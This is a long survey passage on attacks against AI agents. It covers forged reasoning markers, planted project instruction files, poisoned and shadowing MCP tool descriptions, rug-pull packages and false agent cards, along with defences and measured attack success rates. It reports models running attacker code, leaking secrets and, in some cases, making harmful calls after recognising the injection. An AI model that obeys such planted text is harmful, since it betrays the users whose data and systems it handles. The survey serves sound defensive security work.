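The page recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered both figures almost certainly inflated, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people ran the script. The number of victims is unknown.

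The table shows how the parts of the disguise correspond to the features that people and programs use as signs of legitimacy.

| Part of the disguise | Feature it imitated | Impression it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The same model name and a publisher called "Open-OSS" | Name | OpenAI or a related project had published the model |
| OpenAI's description and a link to its documentation | Content | The page described the files it offered |
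| Code for a dummy model and a function named as an integrity check | Content | The script loaded a model and checked its files |
| Fake training output, with no errors or visible windows | Behaviour | The script was working normally |
| Downloads, likes and first place on the trending list | Popularity | Many people had already used the model |

The remaining feature, the channel through which a message reaches a model, was not involved because the page was written for human readers. A reviewer who followed the link to the text-sharing page and found a harmless command would have learned little about what later users would receive.

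Some of the accounts that had liked the page also followed another Hugging Face account, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, nearly two weeks before HiddenLayer's discovery. The repositories were named after other models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, and contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same text-sharing page.

The attackers may have been active on other registries too. One of their servers distributed a program that contacted a server known from an earlier attack through npm. The Hacker News connects the malware in that attack, ValleyRAT, with the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer names no group, but says the two campaigns may be linked and are likely part of a broader operation against open-source software.

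Hugging Face removed the counterfeit after HiddenLayer reported it. An automatic comparison with OpenAI's page might have flagged it earlier, since a nearly identical description from a different publisher is easy to detect. One of ConfuGuard's rules treats such a description as a possible sign of malicious intent, though another treats nearly identical documentation as a sign of a harmless copy. Both rules are reasonable, because many honest users republish popular models, for example after converting them to another file format, and keep much of the original text. The counterfeit differed from these copies by adding an instruction to run a script.

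## Text that poses as a trusted speaker, 2022–2026

The counterfeit Privacy Filter's page had to persuade people to run a script, but an attacker who targets an agent can write for the model instead, making a passage look as if it came from the user, the operator or the model itself. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when attackers mostly typed the text into an application themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the text is placed in a web page or an email that a model later reads.

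### One stream of text

Before each response, the software around a language model joins the instructions, the conversation and any files or web pages into one sequence of tokens, with markers at the start and end of each passage to show its role.

Roles began as a formatting trick, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Early models simply continued a text, so they might follow a question with another question. Users got answers by writing "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it. Developers later replaced these words with formal markers that the software inserts, and added more roles as needed.

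The roles also determine how much authority text has. The operator's instructions, in the system role, take priority over the user's. The tool role covers web pages, files and anything else a tool returns, which the model should treat as information, never as instructions. Many models have another role for their own reasoning, which they write before an answer and then act on.

A formal marker copied into a web page normally doesn't work, because most providers now filter these markers out of incoming text, but the filters stop only exact copies. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. This separation is harder with a language model, because instructions and data are both ordinary language, and users often want the data to influence what the model does.

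### Imitated control markers

In addition to the formal markers, the agent OpenClaw uses its own, written as plain text in the system prompt. Among other things, they separate the model's reasoning from its final answer and list the available skills. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at HiddenLayer (2026) found that OpenClaw did not remove these markers from outside text. They built a web page that used the reasoning marker to make part of the page look like the model's own earlier reasoning. When a user asked for a summary of the page, OpenClaw downloaded and ran the researchers' script without asking for approval.

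The script added instructions to a file in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw copies this file into the system prompt at the start of every new chat and, by default, carries out any tasks in it every 30 minutes. Text from a source with the least authority therefore gained the highest authority, because it was now part of the real system prompt. The agent then regularly checked the researchers' server for new instructions.

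MITRE lists the demonstration as case AML.CS0051. MITRE ATLAS's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) points to a similar weakness in the agent's memory. The memory stores web pages, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how far to trust each, so even a model that respected trust labels would find none there.

As a defence, OpenClaw put a pair of markers around some outside content to show that it was untrusted. It also deleted any copies of those markers inside the content, so that an attacker could not fake the end of the untrusted part. But it deleted only exact copies, and McCauley and colleagues got past it with markers that differed slightly from the real ones. As with typosquatting, the fakes were close enough for the model to accept, but a check for exact spelling missed them. The defence also covered only certain sources, such as Gmail and the tool for fetching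 web pages.

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes another route, in which text from an unauthenticated source ends up inside the user's own message without the victim seeing it. OpenClaw itself mislabels the text, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate a label.

### False retrieved documents

A false document hidden inside a real one can pass for a separate search result. Search software usually separates results with only a title and some formatting, which an attacker can imitate.

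A MITRE ATLAS case study describes a test attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. Researchers from the security company Zenity sent an employee an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve when the employee looked up bank details for a payment. The email contained the attacker's account details and instructions that made Copilot treat those details as a retrieved document and change the source it cited for them. The employee would then have seen the attacker's account number, cited to a source that looked trustworthy.

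This disguise deceives both the model, which treats the passage as a search result, and the person, who relies on the reference the model supplies. The false passage doesn't have to contain instructions, since a wrong account number does harm when simply stated as fact. A filter that looks for instructions in retrieved text could catch the rest of Zenity's email and still miss the number.

Retrieved email can also give an attacker access to data. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the same Microsoft product that let an injection send data out of a company without any action by the user.

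### Planted project instructions

Coding agents read instructions from a text file with a standard name in the folder where they work. Developers use this file, called AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex and CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, to explain how to build and test the project. The agent is supposed to follow the file and recognizes it by its name and location, so an attacker who can put one in the right place doesn't need to imitate any other marker of a trusted speaker. Tool descriptions and skills can carry instructions in much the same way.

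In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a text file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but led Codex to try to install a malicious npm package. The company's software blocked the installation. Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security attributes it to a website, since browsers let a site save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name. Operating systems will not run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't apply this check to text files.

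The company's researchers then tested the attacker's file on Codex, which follows instruction files only in folders that the user has trusted. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. According to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed settings for the whole computer, so every later session in any project would run the code again. Most of the tests used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file's length and mundane content seem to have helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

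Claude Code was fooled less often. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change would have sent the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled, and Claude Code made it about 50% of the time. The two rates come from attacks with different goals, so they do not measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

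Forever Security found that about half of its customers ran an agent inside their Downloads folder, though customers of a company that protects such agents are unlikely to be typical users. The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous, since an agent could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before following one for the first time, with little disruption to legitimate projects.

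Other project files can exploit their location. Google Cloud describes a folder that looked like a coding challenge but contained a malicious settings file, which a code editor processes when a programmer opens the folder. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days after someone submitted it to VirusTotal, which scans files with many such engines.

### Role confusion

In many of these attacks, the malicious text was correctly labeled as tool output, but the model still followed the instructions in it. Ye and colleagues investigated why by measuring which role a model internally assigns to a passage.

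As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property, here the role, from those numbers. Real conversations would be poor material for training it. Reasoning nearly always comes with both the reasoning label and a typical style, so the probe might learn to recognise the style. The researchers therefore took ordinary passages from the web and put each one under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The text was identical every time, so the probe could tell the roles apart only by the label's effect on the hidden states. For each token t with hidden state hₜ, it then gives a probability for each role, such as

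CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ).

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, a common name for a model's reasoning. Userness and Toolness apply the same measure to the user and tool roles.

The researchers first tested the probe on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about gardening. The style of the text determined the result, and the labels made almost no difference. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The reasoning still scored 83% when the researchers removed every label, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. With the user label, its Userness was only 2%.

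A larger test gave a similar result. The researchers relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, which is how an injected command normally reaches an agent. In the four models they examined (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the average Userness of these messages was still 76% to 88%, and their Toolness never exceeded 20%. The researchers also found that the further a token was from the start of the input, the less the models represented it as part of the system prompt, even when the input contained extra system labels. This could explain why models tend to neglect the later parts of long system prompts.

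Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion affects behaviour by attacking six OpenAI models with forged reasoning, meaning outside text that imitates the model's own reasoning. The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, standard attacks worked at most 4% of the time. Putting forged reasoning in the user's message raised the success rate to above 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

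In another test, agents were asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

The quality of the argument hardly affected the success rate, which was 60% for forgeries with deliberately absurd justifications and 63% for those with plausible ones. But when the researchers rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style of a model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning had an average CoTness of 68%, lower than that of the original forgeries.

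The probe's reading also predicted which attacks would work before the model generated any output. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. For ordinary injections against an agent, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest. Userness still predicted success among versions that claimed the same role, so the effect was not only due to some claims being more persuasive than others.

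A probe detects one pattern in the hidden states, and a model could store the label more reliably elsewhere. If so, these models made little use of that record under attack. The failure of most ordinary injections is harder to explain, because the models represented user-style text in tool output mostly as the user's. Ye and colleagues answer that models learn in training to recognise familiar attacks, and can refuse a suspicious command even if they mistake its source. Role confusion would then expose models to attacks without guaranteeing that the attacks work. A model could also do very well on a benchmark of known attacks and remain vulnerable to a new one.

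The forged-reasoning attack worked without changes on three models from Chinese companies, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2. These models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The researchers expected newer models to learn to spot this particular forgery. Outsiders cannot check whether the underlying confusion remains in closed models such as GPT-6, because probing for it requires access to the hidden states.

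### Marking, training and separate channels

Most defences against prompt injection try to make the source of a passage clearer to the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the simplest in *Defending against indirect prompt injection attacks with spotlighting*. Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. The software can put markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it. The last two are harder to counterfeit because the signal runs through the whole passage and an attacker cannot end it early. In tests on GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it. OpenClaw used only markers around the text, the weakest version, and McCauley and colleagues got around it with near-copies of the markers.

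Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The instruction hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions from different roles conflicted, teaching it to follow the one with more authority and ignore the other. This improved its resistance to attacks, including some kinds that were not in the training examples, by up to 63%. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

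Later studies raised doubts about what such training teaches. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged. In other experiments, models trained to separate roles had learned shortcuts, such as relying on a passage's position in the input. Training a model to distrust suspicious text also has drawbacks. A model that learns to doubt anything resembling reasoning must also doubt its own, and one that learns to refuse uploads will refuse some that the user wants.

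Structured queries, introduced in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), separate instructions from data by changing both the software around a model and the model's training. One of the researchers, David Wagner, had studied mimicry attacks in 2002. The software puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers, and deletes anything in the data that resembles those markers. The researchers then train the model to follow instructions only in the first part, using examples with commands hidden in the second. Attacks with hand-written text almost never worked on the resulting models. But an attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate which changes to a text make the model more likely to obey it, and these attacks still succeeded more than half the time on one of the models. The two parts still reach the model as one sequence, so the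 separation depends on what the model has learned.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design from *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), starts from the assumption that a model may obey untrusted text it reads, so it limits what that text can make an agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the dentist's reply among their emails and add the appointment to their calendar. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts a date and time, and creates a calendar entry. A second model reads the email and fills in the date and time, but has no access to tools. If the email contains a command to forward the user's messages, the agent cannot carry it out, because the program has no step that forwards messages.

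The email could still supply harmful values to the program's steps, such as a false address for a message. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and checks the values against a set of rules before each action. A rule might require the user's approval before the agent sends a private document to an address it found in an email.

With its security guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. An agent without the defence completed 84%. The loss is fairly small, but the guarantees cover only the agent's actions, so a malicious email can still give the wrong time for an appointment or distort a summary. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who are asked to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests.

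CaMeL suits tasks that the agent can plan before it reads anything. It is less useful to a programmer who wants an agent to follow the instructions in a project folder. CaMeL would treat the planted file in Downloads as data and prevent it from determining the agent's actions, but the same rule would disable every genuine instruction file.

### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The attacker moves second*. They tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules), using attacks that kept adjusting the text according to the results. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner had defeated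 image detectors in a similar way in 2017.

The twelve defences included spotlighting and structured queries, but not CaMeL. Spotlighting had looked strong against a fixed list of attacks, but an automated search found text that defeated it in more than 95% of cases. The researchers also tested filters that scan text for injections before the model receives it, and these mostly failed too. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people found a way past every defence they faced.

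These attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack, such as many attempts and, for some methods, access to the model's weights. A company that notices repeated failed attacks can block the account. But an attacker can practise privately on an open model or a copy of the same product, as malware authors do with scanners, and needs only one version of the attack that works.

### The figures developers publish

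Developers now report some results for prompt injection in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The table gives figures from 2026. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure for GPT-6 Sol is 100% minus the 97.13% resistance that Cross reports.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
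|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% |
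| GPT-6 Sol | Injection through outside content | 2.87% |

Attack success against Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. On the graphical interface, the rate of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who can choose the scenario will do better than the average.

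GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, so nearly all the remaining risk in OpenAI's tests came from outside content. At a success rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, if each attempt were independent. The companies use different tests, so their figures do not show whose model is safer.

Opus 5 clearly improved on its predecessor in the Gray Swan test. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Even so, The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

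Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces most of the agent's requests for user approval with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested the agent in August 2026, running 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. By ordinary statistics, zero successes in 720 runs would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those tested. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

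In Rehberger's attack, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the site's responses led the agent, through a series of reasonable steps, to run the attacker's code. The attack contained no harmful instruction and did not pose as the user. The agent recognised one suspicious program and refused to run it. A model that perceived roles perfectly might still have run the attacker's code, because the agent decided on every step itself to fulfil a genuine request.

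## Tools and agents that misdescribe themselves, 2025–2026

An agent also chooses its tools mainly by reading descriptions that the tools' developers wrote, so it relies on their claims to decide whether to trust a tool. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, take over another tool's name or function, word a description so that models prefer the tool, or publish a tool that matches its description and change it later.

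### How an agent chooses a tool

Agents get MCP tools from programs called servers, which may run on the user's computer or someone else's. A server sends the agent each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model picks the tool that seems to suit the request and fills in the inputs. It does not see the tool's code, only this information and whatever the tool returns.

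Some agents have too many tools for a model to read about at once, so they choose a tool in two steps, as Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. A search program converts the request and each tool's description into embeddings and keeps the few tools whose embeddings are closest to the request's. The model then picks one of these. Whoever writes a tool's description can influence both steps.

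Tool descriptions are often wrong even when nobody intends harm. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,214 public Python servers. Of the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) had code that did not match, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common fault was a description of something the code could not do. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Carelessness could explain both mismatches, but an attacker could publish the same tools deliberately.

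### Instructions hidden in a description

The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Its example was a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool in an extra input, without mentioning this to the user. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window left out most of the input, including the key, so the user approved what looked like a simple sum.

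In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work. Using 45 public servers with 353 tools, they wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, because its description sets a rule for the other tools, such as that the agent must read a private key as a security check before it creates any file. When the agent follows the rule, a legitimate tool does the harm, which makes the attack harder to notice.

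Across 20 model settings, the attacks worked 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type changed only one detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions more closely. Across four sizes of Qwen3, the attacks worked 15% of the time on average with reasoning turned off and 44.5% with it on. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of the same generation, with a success rate of nearly 100% on GPT-4o.

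Newer models do not fit this pattern. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attacks and 12 software set-ups. Their test included a planted secret to steal and let the agents carry out their tool calls, whereas the earlier benchmark recorded only what a model tried to do. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Attack success |
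|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A low attack success rate can reflect poor tool use rather than caution. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model used tools without an attack, so DeepSeek-R1 may have failed to complete many calls. There is better evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 was cautious, because 223 of its refusals cited the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and made the harmful call anyway.

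This test also counts some attacks as successful without a completed theft. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. In about half of the successes, the agent called one of the attacker's own tools, which only recorded the call, though a real attacker's tool could have passed the data on.

The 45 attacks were the same for every model and drew heavily on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. An attacker who keeps refining the text can succeed much more often. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14.9% of the attacks in MCPTox worked, compared with 84.2% of those in *MCP-ITP* (2026), which used a program to improve poisoned descriptions step by step. The best wording also varies by model. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that websites offer to agents, reports one attack that worked 78% of the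 time on GPT-5.4 and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6, and another that never worked on either.

### Scanning descriptions

Ten days after its warning, Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned descriptions, which it announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Shaikh and Montaruli later tested a simple scanner that flags a description if it contains typical instruction wording or encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters. It stopped 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine contained instructions to use a related tool instead, which are useful but have the same form as an attack.

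The scanner missed some attacks because they were written in another language or read like a company policy. Attacks that combined Chinese or German text with a claim that the action was mandatory worked 66% of the time. Other attacks put the harmful text in a tool's results, which a scanner of tool descriptions doesn't check.

None of the tested frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, checked descriptions for hidden instructions. In nine of the 12 set-ups, the overall success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%, so the model usually mattered far more than the framework.

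Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The developers of LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each reply is reasonable for a single component, but together they leave the model as the main check on what servers supply.

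### Taking over another tool's name or job

Invariant Labs also showed that one server's description can change how an agent uses another server's tools, an attack it called shadowing. It connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious server's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The record of the agent's actions showed only the trusted email tool, so a user would have had to check the recipient of each message to notice.

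An attacker can also give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, as 14 of the 45 attacks in the July 2026 test did. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, so it blocked these attacks before the model saw them. This was the main reason the overall attack success rate against it was only 16.6%. In five other set-ups, the researchers' own connecting code kept the malicious tool when two tools shared a name, because the software would otherwise have failed or dropped one of them. Refusing duplicate names is a simple and useful rule, but it does not stop shadowing, in which the malicious tool can have any name.

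Names can mislead before an agent is running. On npm, an official package often has a namespace in front of its name, and anyone may be able to register the same name without it. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, described a package that used the name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database without its namespace. When installed, the package sent the computer's name and other details to an outside address. The address contained the words "canary-log", so the package may have been a researcher's experiment to count mistaken installations.

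### Descriptions that models prefer

An attacker who wants an agent to run a malicious tool has to make the model choose it over honest tools that do the same job. For a description d, the attacker writes m likely requests for the job, q₁ to qₘ, and tries to maximise

S(d) = (number of requests for which the model picks d) / m.

ToolHijacker, an attack that Shi, Yuan and colleagues introduced in April 2025, uses a malicious tool's description to get an agent to choose that tool. The attacker needs no access to the target agent and instead develops the description on a private imitation, built with another model, another search program and a made-up set of tools. The first part of the description resembles likely requests, so that the search program finds the tool, and the second part leads the model to pick it. With descriptions developed on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o picked the malicious tool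 96.4% of the time.

The researchers also tested existing defences. Structured queries, which train a model to ignore instructions in data, did not help, and one version of the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, missed 85.7% of that version's malicious descriptions at a false positive rate below 1%.

Many of these earlier descriptions contained conspicuous phrases, such as an order to always choose the tool. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) avoids such phrases by also optimising for natural language. Its program starts with variants of a legitimate tool's description and tests which tool a practice model picks. A second language model then rewrites the description, using examples of earlier successes and failures, and tries to keep its perplexity below that of the original. Feedback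 limited to whether each attempt had worked gave a success rate of 40%. With the examples and other improvements, the average rose to 83%, and the descriptions succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5, which was not used as a practice model.

Scanners detected at most 4.25% of these descriptions, and participants in a user study found them less suspicious than those from other attacks. This is unsurprising, because a persuasive description need not contain any instruction or false statement. Honest publishers also have a reason to write persuasive descriptions. *ToolTweak* (2025) studies a publisher who uses the platform's usage statistics to keep rewriting a tool's name and description so that it is chosen over competitors. A registry would struggle to ban this without also banning good advertising, so it has to look at what the tool does.

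### Harm in the code

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing scanners can find harmful code in tools. They had language models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing files, deleting records or tying up the processor. Commercial models with safety training wrote these tools for one to three cents each. The researchers made 1,300 tools that did nothing but harm, and inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools in a way designed to keep them working as advertised. They also collected 4,846 benign tools from 1,147 repositories.

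The table gives each scanner's average results across all the behaviours.

| Scanner | Recall on purely harmful tools | Recall on real tools with harmful code | False positive rate on benign repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
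| Any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

Semgrep and Bandit look for suspicious patterns in code. The AntGroup, Tencent and Cisco scanners use language models and are designed specifically for agent tools. Tencent's scanner flagged 37% of the real tools with harmful code and 38% of the benign repositories, so its warnings were almost useless for identifying malicious tools. A warning from Cisco's scanner raised the odds that a tool was malicious about 60-fold, but it completely missed some kinds of harm, such as inserting false records into an agent's memory.

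Hu and colleagues report that the six scanners combined were right 81% of the time. This figure is misleading because 86% of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have been right more often. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious, so the false alarms seem to be real errors.

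The code alone may not show whether a tool is malicious, because uploading a file is theft in one tool and the purpose of another. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the code with the tool's description. DCIChecker, the program that Shi, Zhang and colleagues used for their survey, does this. It collects the tool's main function, the functions that it calls and any sensitive operations. It then asks a language model two questions: whether the description and code agree, and whether they conflict. If the answers contradict each other, the model reviews the arguments for both and decides. On real tools, asking only the first question found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but 21% of the warnings were wrong.

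On 400 hand-checked tools, DCIChecker found 97.5% of the 197 mismatches, and 96% of its warnings were right. Agent Scan, a scanner from the company Snyk that looks for security risks rather than mismatches as such, flagged 50 of the 197. The 97.5% figure overstates DCIChecker's recall in the full survey, because half of the 400 tools were ones it had flagged, whereas in the full survey it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. It missed five mismatches among the 200 passed tools in the test. At that rate, it missed about 380 in the full survey and found about 1,830, which puts its recall at about 83%, though an estimate from five cases is rough.

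A mismatch also doesn't prove malice, so someone still has to review the warnings. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions a different approach, TRUSTDESC, which writes a new description from the code so the agent doesn't have to rely on the tool author's. Neither method works when a tool runs on its publisher's server and the code is private.

### Tools that change after approval

Invariant Labs' April 2025 warning also covered rug pulls, in which a server sends a new description after the user has approved the old one. The company recommended that the agent's software store a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and check the current description against it before each use. In July 2026, none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared new descriptions with old ones. The developers of MCP's software kit rejected a report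 about this and said the program running the agent should review tool calls instead.

An alert of this kind would not have stopped the best-known real case, because only the code changed. Postmark, a service for sending email, confirmed that it had published an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. Someone else copied its code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

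The disguise was convincing because the name and nearly all of the code were Postmark's, and Koi found that the publisher's account had a real name and a history of legitimate projects. The tool's description also remained accurate, since it still sent email. The model received only confirmation that each message had been sent. Koi noticed the attack because its software checks for changes in behaviour between versions of a package.

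ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the long list of harmless versions covered only two days, though Koi warned that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, though installed copies kept working. A public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September.

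Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% of them were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The email company Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those downloads may have been of clean versions or made by automated systems, so Koi's estimate could easily be too high.

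A user who had pinned one of the first 15 versions would have been safe. Comparing the tool's description with its code might also have caught the change, since an honest description of an email tool would not explain a hidden recipient.

### Agents that vouch for themselves

Agents can also hand tasks to other agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, gives each agent an "agent card", a short file in which its operator states the agent's name, provider, abilities and web address, and how other agents should log in. An agent that needs help reads the available cards and picks an agent. Like MCP, A2A describes these abilities mainly in ordinary language, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues note.

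An attacker could therefore write a card that describes their agent as the best for every task, or copy the name and description of a trusted company's agent. If another agent relies on the card, the attacker receives the task and any private data sent with it, and can return false results. Like a poisoned tool description, the card could also contain hidden instructions. A signature can show who issued a card but not whether its claims are true.

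There seem to be no well-documented public cases of attackers using a false agent card against real users, so the concern rests on demonstrations and on the similarity between agent cards and tool descriptions. The success rates for false tool descriptions may not apply to agent cards, because companies can limit their agents to a short list of known partners. But false cards would be harder to detect than false tool descriptions, since an agent usually runs on its operator's own computers, where outsiders can't compare its code with the card.

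## Counterfeit agent skills, 2026

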